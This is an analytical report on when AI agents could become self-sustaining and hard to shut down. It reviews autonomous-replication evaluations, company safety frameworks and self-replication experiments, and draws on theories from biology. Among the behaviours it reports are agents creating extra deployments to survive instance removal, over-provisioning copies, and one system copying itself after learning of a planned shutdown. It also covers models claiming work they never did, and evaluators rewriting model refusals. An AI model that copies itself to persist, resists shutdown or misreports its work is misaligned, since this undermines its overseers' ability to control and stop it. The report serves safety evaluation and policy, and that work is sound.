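# When an AI-driven process becomes self-sustaining beyond human control: tests from theories of biological autonomy and autocatalysis

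## What "self-sustaining" and "beyond human control" mean

A process is self-sustaining when its own activity maintains the conditions it needs to continue in a specified environment. It is beyond human control when people cannot stop it in time without consequences they would find unacceptable. A process can meet either condition without the other, though discussions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often combine them by imagining a program that spreads across the internet, earns the money it needs to keep running and cannot be shut down.

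The difference matters in practice because AI developers and government institutes now test for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability of an AI system to obtain resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles without human help. A good score is evidence that a system has this ability, but it does not show whether a process using that ability would keep going, or whether people could stop it if it did.

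### Models, weights and agents

The AI models discussed here are programs that have learned from very large amounts of data. What a model learns is stored in a file of numbers called weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the weights as the strengths of the connections in a network of simple processing units, which training adjusts until the model makes fewer mistakes. Running the trained model to get output is called inference. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who copies the file gets the trained model for little more than the price of storage.

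An agent is a model together with the software that lets it take actions, such as running programs or making payments. This software typically includes a memory, a web browser and code that feeds the result of each action back to the model so that it can produce the next action. An agent therefore runs in a loop, and each pass requires more inference, which somebody has to pay for.

The loop needs a copy of the weights somewhere, chips able to run them, electricity and, for almost any useful work, a network connection. It usually needs money too, since most hardware belongs to someone who charges rent. Many agents send their requests over the internet to a model that a company hosts and bills for. Such an agent is little more than a small program with an account, and if the company closes the account, the agent stops working, however much money it has. An agent that runs its own copy of the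 weights does not need a company to host the model for it, but it does need a much more expensive server.

### Keeping going, given an environment

Nothing keeps itself going without some supply from outside, so the definition needs the words "given a stated environment". In 1994 a panel convened by NASA suggested defining life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. According to Benner (2010), in *Q&A*, the panelists meant by "self-sustaining" that life must not depend on an intelligent keeper to provide its food. They did not mean to rule out eating.

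That reading is hard to apply to software, because nearly everything an agent consumes comes from people. A company that rents servers to anyone who pays, and has no interest in this particular agent, seems more like part of the environment than a keeper. It seems more like a keeper if its engineers help the agent recover from every crash. An analyst has to specify which supplies count as environment before asking whether the rest sustains itself.

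Liu (2020), in *On the definition of a self-sustaining chemical reaction system*, makes the same demand in a form that a chemist can test. Raw material flows into a stirred tank at a constant rate and the mixture flows out at the same rate. Write $f$ for the inflow, $\xi$ for what the tank holds at the start, $\xi_0$ for a tank holding only solvent, and $f'$ for the outflow once things have settled down. The reactions are self-sustaining if

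$$f'_{\xi,f} \neq f \quad \text{and} \quad f'_{\xi_0,f} = f.$$

If the right molecules are present at the start, the reactions continue for as long as the inflow does. Otherwise they never begin. Liu's example is a model of the formose reaction, which builds sugars out of formaldehyde. If formaldehyde flows into a tank that already holds a little sugar, the reactions continue indefinitely, but if the tank holds only solvent, the formaldehyde flows out without reacting. If the tank starts with sugar but the feed is glyceraldehyde instead, the reactions die out. The same network can therefore sustain itself in one setting and not in another, so Liu holds that the term "self-sustaining" makes sense only once someone has specified the inflow and the starting condition. For an agent, that would mean specifying at least the price of servers, the demand for its work and its opening balance.

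These definitions come from biologists and chemists, who have had to say exactly what self-maintenance involves because organisms are the standard example of it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes autonomy in organisms as compatible with a constant exchange of matter and energy with the surroundings. What distinguishes an organism is that it maintains the structures that channel those flows. *Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) proposes that AI policy borrow from the definition of life because its criteria are measurable, whereas debates about what an advanced machine would want are speculative. Using these criteria does not require deciding that any software is alive.

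### Being out of reach

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. In their loss-of-control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The definition needs to include cost because cutting the power to enough data centres would stop almost any software, so hardly anything would count as uncontrollable if cost were ignored. Time matters for a similar reason, since an intervention that works only after the damage is done is of little use.

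The field has no settled definition of loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports a search of the literature on AI, and then on defence, aviation and nuclear safety, that found no definition policymakers could act on. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This is much broader than being able to stop a given process. Under this definition, a society that could switch off all its AI systems might still have lost control of things it cares about. The paper also argues that control always belongs to someone, which matters for the narrower question of stopping a process too. A hosting company can shut down the copy of an agent on its own servers but not a copy on a competitor's. A government with authority over both companies might be able to shut down both.

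A self-sustaining process may be easy to stop, as a candle flame is. Publicly released model weights are the reverse case. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall them, because even if hosting sites take the file down, which hinders casual users, others will have stored it or posted it elsewhere. But the file does not sustain itself. It earns no money and makes no copies, and it would go unused if people lost interest.

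The two conditions are more sharply separated in EternalSeedBox, a program that Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built and describe in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*. It rents a server with Bitcoin, distributes freely licensed videos from it, and rents another server for a new copy of itself when it has money to spare. It follows fixed rules and contains no AI model. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the actual code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a server marketplace. With a simulated income, the fleet sustained itself at between 40 and 80 live servers over 510 days, during which 268 servers started up and 190 dropped out. But each copy also checks a single online code repository every sixty seconds and installs any new version it finds, so whoever can write to the repository can change the entire fleet and could presumably shut it down. Dogariu and Pouwelse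 mention a voting scheme, still in development, as a more resilient alternative. Adopting it would change who controls the fleet without affecting its finances.

### Four test cases

Definitions of "self-sustaining" tend to include too much or exclude things that plainly persist. Testing them against a few familiar processes and one imagined one helps catch these mistakes.

The heat of a candle flame melts wax, which the wick draws up, and turns it to vapour that burns and gives off more heat. The flame thus maintains its own temperature and vapour supply, while the wax and oxygen come from outside. It is self-sustaining on the broad definition, even though a breath can put it out. On Liu's stricter definition, burning hydrogen qualifies in its early stages because it needs certain reactive fragments to get going and then produces more of them, but burning carbon does not qualify because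 it needs only a high enough temperature. However, Liu's model treats the speed constants of the reactions as fixed in advance, so it cannot represent heat as a product that sustains the fire, which is how a candle stays alight. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) groups candles with tornadoes and the water cycle, as loops of processes that need not meet the more demanding standard set for organisms. Meeting a criterion that a candle can also meet is weak evidence that a process is dangerous.

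Biological viruses are a test case for the opposite mistake. Hossaini notes that a virus is inert outside a living cell, whereas bacteria process energy and act on their surroundings. A virus can reproduce only by using a cell's machinery. A definition that requires something to have its own metabolism therefore excludes viruses, even though an epidemic can persist for years despite determined efforts to end it.

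A conventional computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, usually by exploiting a flaw in their software. It needs no income, because the owners of the infected machines already pay for the hardware and electricity. But its code is fixed, so when people repair the flaw it depends on, it cannot find another.

The last example is an imagined AI agent that does paid work online and uses the proceeds to rent its own server. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes stages by which such a system might become independent of its makers. At the second stage, the agent's expected revenue covers its running costs, but it still depends on one host or one account, and shutting that down disables it no matter how much money it has. The rented-server agent begins at this stage, as one copy on one machine. It may be financially self-sustaining,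 but an employee of the hosting company can still shut it down in a minute.

### Ability, tendency and state

People who evaluate AI systems distinguish capabilities from propensities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. A propensity is what a system tends to do. An agent might be able to rent a server and copy itself there, for example, but never do so unless instructed. Bengio and colleagues treat both as ingredients of loss of control and add a third, the deployment environment, which covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI has access to and what it has permission to do.

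A process's current state is distinct from its abilities. It includes how many copies are running, whether their income exceeds their costs, and whether their number is rising or falling. EternalSeedBox shows that a program with the same abilities can end up in very different states. In one run, Dogariu and Pouwelse gave the fleet €10,000 and nothing afterwards. It grew to 33 servers and had run out of money by day 153. In the run with a continuing income, the fleet was still operating when the test ended. The program had the same ability to copy itself and the same rules for when to do so in both runs. The difference was in their income, so testing the program alone could not have shown which run would last.

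For the same reason, a capability threshold differs from a tipping point. A capability threshold is the level of test performance at which a developer or regulator says that stronger safeguards are needed, and it can be set cautiously. A tipping point is where a process begins to grow or persist by itself. It depends on the process and its surroundings rather than on anyone's choice, and it can move while the agent stays the same. If server rents halve, an agent that was slowly going broke may start to break even without having learned anything. A highly capable agent whose work nobody buys may be well short of the tipping point, while a simple program with a steady income is past it. There may still be good reasons to set a capability threshold early, particularly if the tipping point is hard to locate, but an agent that passes the threshold has not necessarily reached the tipping point.

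### One agent, many copies, or a process with people in it

*The essence of life* objects to part of the NASA definition of life because no individual system can undergo Darwinian evolution. Only a lineage can, since evolution consists in descendants differing from their ancestors. Self-maintenance raises a similar question about whether the term applies to the individual or the group. The EternalSeedBox fleet sustained itself to the end of the test even though 190 of its servers dropped out. A virus particle does nothing outside a cell, but the epidemic it belongs to may still be spreading. Qu and colleagues explicitly argue that once an AI agent can start new copies of itself elsewhere, persistence belongs to the lineage and any single copy is expendable.

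The unit can also be larger than any population of agents. Suppose a firm's agents earn money, and its managers spend the money on more agents. No agent in the firm could last a week without the staff who pay the bills and replace broken machines, but the firm as a whole may keep going with people's willing help. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for cases where broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance on it, and Chin and colleagues discuss work by Kulveit and others on economies, cultures and states drifting gradually out of line with what people want. Any participant can withdraw from such a process, but one withdrawal may make no difference. Shutting down one of the firm's servers, for example, stops an agent but leaves the larger process running if the staff would order a new server the same afternoon.

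## How current evaluations and company rules set their thresholds

In 2023 the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, tested whether agents running on the best models of the day could sustain themselves. The team coined the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities involved. Most later tests follow its approach of breaking survival into separate tasks and counting how many an agent can do.

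### The 2023 report

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, defines ARA as four things a system must be able to do without human help: make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime; turn money or other resources into computing power; install its weights and supporting software on new machines and improve itself; and notice when a strategy has failed and try another.

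The list does not include escaping from the developer. Kinniment and colleagues left it out deliberately because someone might leak or steal the weights, and they wanted a threshold that would still be useful for judging the risk in that case. They cared about ARA partly because of control, since it is much harder to put limits on what a system might do if it could run for years and have thousands or millions of copies. But they did not try to measure how long copies would last or how many there would be.

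Their 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to stealing a university login by email from a student who had agreed to be the target. The team built three agents on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and a person graded each of the 48 runs as complete, partially complete or not complete. Human overseers checked actions that could affect the outside world and sometimes simulated the results. When a model refused a task, the overseers rewrote its refusal into something like a promise to make a plan, to test its ability rather than its inclination. They did this ten times in the run of the email task that the report describes.

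The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the email task, one agent researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the login page and got stuck signing up for web hosting. Another agent had to make sure its own program would restart after a crash. It wrote a faulty restart script and tested it with a command that would have shut the agent down if its real program had been on that machine.

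Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they thought were easier than ARA, so an agent capable of ARA should complete most or all of them. Failure was therefore much stronger evidence about ARA than success would have been, and they concluded that these agents were far from the threshold. They also warned that the result might not hold for the next generation of models, or even for the same models after more training. The released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had not trained it for anything like ARA.

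### RepliBench

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a much larger test on the same principle in 2025. For AISI's *RepliBench*, researchers adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work backwards from a failure to the events that would have to cause it. They started from an AI system replicating across the internet and arrived at four domains:

- **Obtaining weights.** In one task the agent must copy a set of weights to another server past security measures of varying strength, such as encryption.
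- **Replicating onto compute.** The agent must set up working copies of itself across a network of machines, and the test checks whether a copy can then do the same.
- **Obtaining resources.** Tasks include opening an account with a cloud company, and forging an identity card and a matching selfie to pass the kind of identity check that banks use.
- **Persistence.** The agent must keep access to its new machines and avoid coming back under human control. In one task it builds a system for directing a network of machines, following a fixed specification.

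The four domains contain 20 families of tasks. AISI counts 86 individual tasks in its diagram of the benchmark but 65 in the accompanying text. The agents worked in sealed test environments, with simulated versions of payment processors and cloud companies where possible.

AISI reports scores as "pass@10", which credits an agent with a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of a pass is

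$$1 - (1 - p)^{10}.$$

This reaches 50% when $p$ is only about 6.7%, so an agent can have an even chance of passing a task that it fails on fourteen of every fifteen attempts. The measure suits an evaluator who wants early warning of an ability that appears only occasionally. It is a poor guide to whether a process would keep going, because that depends on the consequences of each failure. Mistyping a command wastes a few seconds, but failing an identity check might close the account and alert the company. At this success rate, an agent that had only one attempt at each of four such steps would get through all of them about once in 50,000 tries.

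AISI tested seven models and published charts for the best five. The strongest scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions counted. The models did well on tasks with a clearly defined interface, such as a cloud company's website or a cryptocurrency wallet. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check, often because they tried to draw the card from simple shapes in code. They also struggled to get past the more realistic defences around weights and to set up copies that would reliably stay running.

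Developers have since replaced the models behind these scores several times. AISI reported a clear upward trend and expected the identity check to become easier, because image generators had improved since the tests. The defences around model weights may also be easier to get past now. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. One way to meet that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

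Under AISI's model of how replication would happen, an agent that cannot do all the benchmark's tasks probably cannot replicate, but an agent that can do them all might still fail to combine them. A developer could use a low score in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, as evidence that the system cannot replicate.

This argument could be wrong in two ways. First, the score may understate what the model can do. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks without taking any action, skip parts that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. Second, some of the tasks may be unnecessary. EternalSeedBox, the server-renting program without an AI model, would fail nearly every task in RepliBench. Its simulated fleet kept going anyway, because it paid in Bitcoin, had a steady income and did not need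 to steal model weights. An AI agent that rents access to somebody else's model could also avoid having to steal weights.

### Replicating while something removes the copies

RepliBench tests what agents can do when told to do it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory report now at version 1.5, examines whether agents copy themselves when their instructions mention only some other goal. The researchers put agents on a cluster of servers run by Kubernetes, widely used software that maintains a requested number of instances, or running copies, of a program. Each such request is called a deployment.

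The agent was told to keep its own service available to users. It was also told that the cluster was short of resources and that existing services might lose instances. An automated process then kept removing instances from the agent's deployment. Requesting more instances in the same deployment helped only briefly, because the process removed those too. The solution was to create a separate deployment that the process was not targeting.

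Liu and colleagues recorded whether the agent reached four milestones: checking the state of its deployment, deciding to counteract the losses, launching at least one new instance, and finally moving to a separate deployment. They also measured the overuse rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent went beyond three instances, and the aggregate overuse count, which is the total surplus across all of a model's runs. The table gives the results for 7 of the 21 model variants they tested.

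| Model | Launched a new instance | Moved to a separate deployment | Overuse rate | Aggregate overuse count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% | 90 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% | 42 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

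Eighteen of the 21 variants launched a new instance at least once, but only seven ever moved to a separate deployment. Qwen 2.5 72B kept requesting nine instances in the original deployment while the count it was monitoring fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made the opposite mistake. In one run, it set up a working replacement, then created another because the old deployment was still shrinking.

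The success rate for the last milestone is hard to interpret as a measure of danger, because an agent that moves to a new deployment is competently following its instructions. The overuse figures are better evidence of a tendency to make more copies than the job needs. Even then, the agent was starting copies from a stored package on a cluster where someone else had provided the weights, hardware and electricity. Whether that counts as self-replication is a separate dispute. Unlike most tests, the scenario includes a process that removes copies. But an agent completes the last milestone by creating the new deployment, so the result does not show how long that deployment would last if that process or an administrator tried to remove it.

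Liu and colleagues don't say what level on any of these measures should lead a developer to act. Their percentages are also imprecise. All are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs per model, and seven successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) uses the same milestones and overuse measures. Its results for two DeepSeek models and the smallest Llama model match those of Liu and colleagues exactly, so the two publications probably report the same runs and should not count as independent evidence. It also compares two settings. The average number of surplus instances was substantially higher, and varied more from run to run, when agents faced the removal of their instances than when they only had to handle a changing load of requests. Liu and colleagues summarise the changing-load experiment.

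The first version of the Shanghai report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), describes runs of that load-handling experiment in which the instructions prohibited taking extra resources. One agent's replication rate fell to 20%, then rose to 30% when the researchers added a threat of shutdown. If this test also had ten runs, the rise amounts to one run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not replicate under the prohibition, with or without the threat, although it replicated in 70% of runs in the later scenario. A developer therefore could not assume that a replication rate measured in one situation would hold in a deployment with different instructions.

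### What the companies' rules now say

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set their capability thresholds in a published framework. All three once gave replication or autonomy a prominent place, but have since moved it to a lower category or merged it into something broader.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, introduced in September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication. Anthropic also used a lower "yellow line" as a warning level. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes the definition of this line. A model reached it with an aggregate success rate of at least 50% on five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, and one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. By the same arithmetic as for RepliBench, an agent that succeeded in one attempt in fifteen would have had an even chance of reaching the line. The commentary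 also complains that the policy was confusing about which tasks defined the threshold and which were meant to warn of it.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. According to *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the new version reduced the replication threshold to a parenthetical note that the ability might warrant attention. The main autonomy threshold now concerned an AI system's ability to do AI research. The commentary adds that the old policy aimed at containment, which covered both a model escaping by copying itself elsewhere and people stealing it, while the new one dealt only with security.

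Anthropic gives no reason for this change in its public log of revisions. Later entries, up to version 3.3 in May 2026, cover thresholds for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons but do not mention replication. They also show the company relying less on test scores alone. In February 2026 it said that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its AI research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore committed to publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models.

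Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked replication under a category called Model Autonomy, which it then split up. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category, with thresholds and required safeguards. It makes autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) a Research Category, which means OpenAI studies it but has set no threshold. OpenAI said its threat models for ARA, its accounts of how the ability would lead to severe harm, were not mature enough for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive. To qualify as a Tracked Category, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI left open the possibility of making ARA a Tracked Category later.

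OpenAI defines ARA as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its own operations, and commit illegal activities that together cause severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition therefore requires severe harm as well as a process that sustains itself and is hard to stop. A fleet of agents that covered its own running costs and resisted shutdown for years would fall outside it if the fleet did only modest damage. A company has good reasons to concentrate on catastrophes, but this definition makes it hard to recognise a self-sustaining process before the harm has happened.

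OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers the subject under loss of control. The highest of its three tiers describes a model that outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects and can operate by itself for long periods. Such a model could, for example, acquire resources and expand its capacity despite active countermeasures. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. Like AISI, it acknowledges that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a tier, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

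In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, saying it needed a broader approach. The announcement also includes a rule about the speed of intervention, which is rare in these documents. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. These time limits are useful for judging control, but they apply to OpenAI's own systems, where staff can pause any activity. They don't measure how long it would take to stop a copy on someone else's server.

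Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a domain for autonomy alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's archive entry, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). In February 2025 the company added an approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, no longer has a separate domain for autonomy. It covers misuse, machine learning research and misalignment, which roughly means a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, notes that the company merged the machine learning research and misalignment domains, and criticises it for still relying on internal judgement with little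 outside accountability.

### What the scores leave out

These tests typically measure an agent's success rate on component tasks, and companies' replication thresholds take the same form. This is a sensible way to find which abilities an agent lacks, and it is safer than releasing the agent to see what happens, although some researchers have since run complete replication experiments in controlled settings. But a success rate doesn't show whether a process can sustain itself, because that depends on rates and amounts over time. An agent could pass every task in RepliBench and still run out of money because it earned $20 a day on a server that cost $30 a day.

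*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark for self-replication, goes further than most in this direction. An agent scores higher for making its first copy quickly and for doing little that a monitor could detect, and lower for going over budget. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five task scores, so a very poor result on one task pulls down the whole score. This reflects how the weakest step limits a whole process. However, an agent that stays within a budget the tester provides may not be able to earn its own, and a copy made quickly may not survive for long.

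The table lists each quantity an evaluator would need to judge whether a process could continue, alongside the closest quantity that existing tests measure.

| Quantity | Closest existing measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Liu and colleagues remove instances from the agent's original deployment | The rate at which replacement copies stop working |
| Running costs | *SOCK* penalises overspending | Income to set against the cost |
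| Dependence on people | AISI tests whether an agent can pass an identity check | Which people or companies could withdraw something the agent needs |
| Number of copies | Liu and colleagues count surplus instances | How many are still running later |
| Duration | AISI tests whether an agent can build systems for keeping access | Whether the agent keeps that access for weeks or months |

Dependence on people is the easiest of these to overlook, because testers often provide the help before the test begins. Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents cloud accounts, a telephone service, an email address and a debit card for the tasks that needed them. This was reasonable, because an agent that failed to open an email account would otherwise never have reached the harder steps. But someone could also have stopped the agent through any of those accounts, and a task-completion score does not show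 how many it was still using at the end.

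## Self-replication: when does a copy count?

A report that an AI system has "replicated itself" can mean that it installed a working model on a second machine once, or that its copies went on making copies for a week. Comparing such results requires a definition that specifies what a copy has to be able to do.

Copying a file is too weak a test of self-replication. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and backup software copies them automatically. In both cases the model does none of the work, and the new copy does nothing until someone installs it on suitable hardware and starts it. By this test, a photocopied page would also count as self-replicating. A better definition is that something self-replicates in a stated environment when its own activity produces a separate new instance that can do the same. The requirement that the new instance can also replicate is central to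 the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-replication.

### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann took up the question in the late 1940s. The fullest account of his answer is *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks completed and published in 1966, after von Neumann's death. Von Neumann started from the puzzle that a machine seems to have to be more complicated than any machine it builds, because it must contain both a plan of the product and the means to carry it out. If so, each generation would be simpler than the last, and the line would soon end.

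Von Neumann's solution was a machine with four parts:

- The constructor, $A$, builds a machine from a description of it, using parts from the surroundings.
- The copier, $B$, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- The controller, $C$, runs the constructor and the copier, then puts the duplicate description into the new machine and releases it.
- The description, $\phi(X)$, specifies how to build some machine $X$.

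Running the machine once gives

$$(A+B+C)+\phi(X)\;\to\;(A+B+C)+\phi(X)\;+\;X+\phi(X).$$

If $X$ is $A+B+C$ itself, the offspring is the same as the parent and can repeat the process.

The constructor follows the description as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Without the copier, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. Cells also use DNA in both ways. They read genes to make proteins, and they copy the DNA before dividing, regardless of what it codes for.

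An offspring without the description would work but could not reproduce. The scheme also allows for extra machinery, $D$, which every descendant inherits if the description covers $A+B+C+D$. For an agent, $D$ might be the ability to do paid work.

An agent's description consists of its weights, the software that lets it act, and its instructions. The instructions are easy to overlook, but a copy that has the weights and software and no instruction to replicate will stay idle until it receives a request. The copier is an ordinary file-copying command, and the constructor is the set of steps the agent takes to install the files and start the model.

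An AI agent copies itself onto a computer that has already been built, whereas von Neumann's self-replicating machine builds a copy of itself from simple parts. Von Neumann recognised that the choice of parts matters, because self-replication becomes trivial if the parts are large enough.

### Viruses, bacteria and what the environment supplies

Biologists have the same difficulty with viruses. A virus particle is little more than genetic material in a protein shell. The cell it infects supplies the energy, raw materials and ribosomes, which are the machines that build proteins. The bacterium *E. coli*, by contrast, makes its own ribosomes and can grow in water containing only glucose and a few mineral salts. Between the two are bacteria such as *Chlamydia*, which have their own ribosomes but can grow only inside a host's cells.

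All of these replicate, but each depends on a different environment to do so. An agent that relies on a company's hosted model resembles a virus. One that carries its own weights is a little closer to the bacterium, though it could never make the computer it runs on.

Replication requires no intelligence if the environment is favourable enough. Conventional computer worms also replicate when they reach machines with a flaw they can exploit. One such worm, WannaCry, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017.

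### Four grades of copy

Von Neumann's requirement and the dependence on an environment suggest a test with four grades, each of which includes the ones before it:

1. **Copied:** everything in the description exists on another machine.
2. **Working:** the copy runs there, and would keep running if the original stopped.
3. **Fertile:** the copy makes a working copy of its own.
4. **Independent:** the chain continues without any help from the original or from the people who launched it.

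To apply the last grade, we have to decide what counts as help. One workable rule is to imagine that the experimenters switch off their equipment and go home, and to count as help whatever stops when they leave. A cloud company's servers would still be there, so they are part of the environment. If a researcher has to restart the agent after each copy, that counts as help.

By these grades, the agents that requested extra instances from a Kubernetes cluster in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests made working copies, in an environment that did nearly all the construction. EternalSeedBox, the server-renting program, made fertile copies in simulation.

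Four research groups have let AI systems attempt all or most of the process. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 systems at Fudan University in Shanghai. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, looked for chains of copies. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-driven worm released into a sealed network. The most recent experiment is *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026), by two Anthropic researchers.

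| Experiment | Working copies | Copies that made copies | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 11 of 32 systems made one | Not part of the test | An accessible machine and an instruction to replicate |
| Air and colleagues | Up to 33% of runs, for models copying themselves | A chain of three | Vulnerable servers, one after another |
| Guan and colleagues | On 20.4 of 33 machines, on average | Up to seven generations | Vulnerable machines and, at first, a model running outside the network |
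| Zhou and Freeman | On all 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials | Only under the direction of a model elsewhere | Open devices and the directing model's server |

### Copies that work

Pan and colleagues counted a copy only if it ran on a separate device and had the same functions as the original. Black, Stickland and colleagues had scored the component skills separately in RepliBench, but the systems Pan's team tested at Fudan had to complete the whole sequence without help. Each system combined a model with the same general-purpose agent software and had ten attempts. Pan's team mainly chose open models so that the copies would not depend on a company's server.

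An attempt counted as a success if both the model and the agent software were running on the target and responding to queries. The smallest model to succeed had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. It succeeded in 10% of attempts. The rate reached 70% for a model with 123 billion parameters.

These copies meet the standard for working, since they could keep running without the original. Pan and colleagues say that a copy with the same functions has the potential to replicate again. That is plausible, but a copy could pass their test by answering queries, without ever trying to replicate. They also report some successful runs in harder situations, including one in which a system working on an unrelated task encountered information about a planned shutdown and copied itself without being instructed to. This is evidence about how systems tend to behave, but the copy still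 met only the standard for working.

*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a LessWrong commentary on an earlier Fudan paper, accepts that the agents could copy themselves onto other file systems and adjust to errors. But it says they had not met the broader threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation set by METR, whose predecessor coined the term. It also suggests asking what kinds of red line exist, rather than whether systems have crossed a single one.

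Air and colleagues made the task harder by requiring the agent to gain control of a deliberately vulnerable server before copying anything to it. The table gives the share of runs that ended with a responding copy on the first target.

| Model | Weights it copied | Successes in runs without a refusal | Successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
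| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 85 | 0% |
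| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 | 0% |

Gaining control of the target was often easier than producing a working copy. In the 47 runs where it did not refuse, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control 30 times but produced a working copy only 9 times. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after agents gained control to agents running out of working memory or file transfers timing out.

### Copies that make copies

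To test whether the copies could themselves replicate, Air and colleagues saved the exact state of a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, then ran that copy against a new target. They repeated this with the next generation. The success rates at the three steps were 19%, 9% and 6%, excluding refusals. The targets also changed at each step, so the fall doesn't show that the copies deteriorated.

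If every copy had a single attempt and never refused, a chain would complete all three steps about once in 900 tries. Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring ability, but a refusal ends a branch just as a failure does. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third step. Counting refusals at the observed rates reduces the chance of a complete chain to about one in 11,000.

However, a failed attempt does not necessarily destroy the copy that made it. At a 6% success rate, a copy that could try eleven times would have roughly an even chance of succeeding at least once. Whether a chain grows therefore depends on how many attempts each copy gets before someone removes it.

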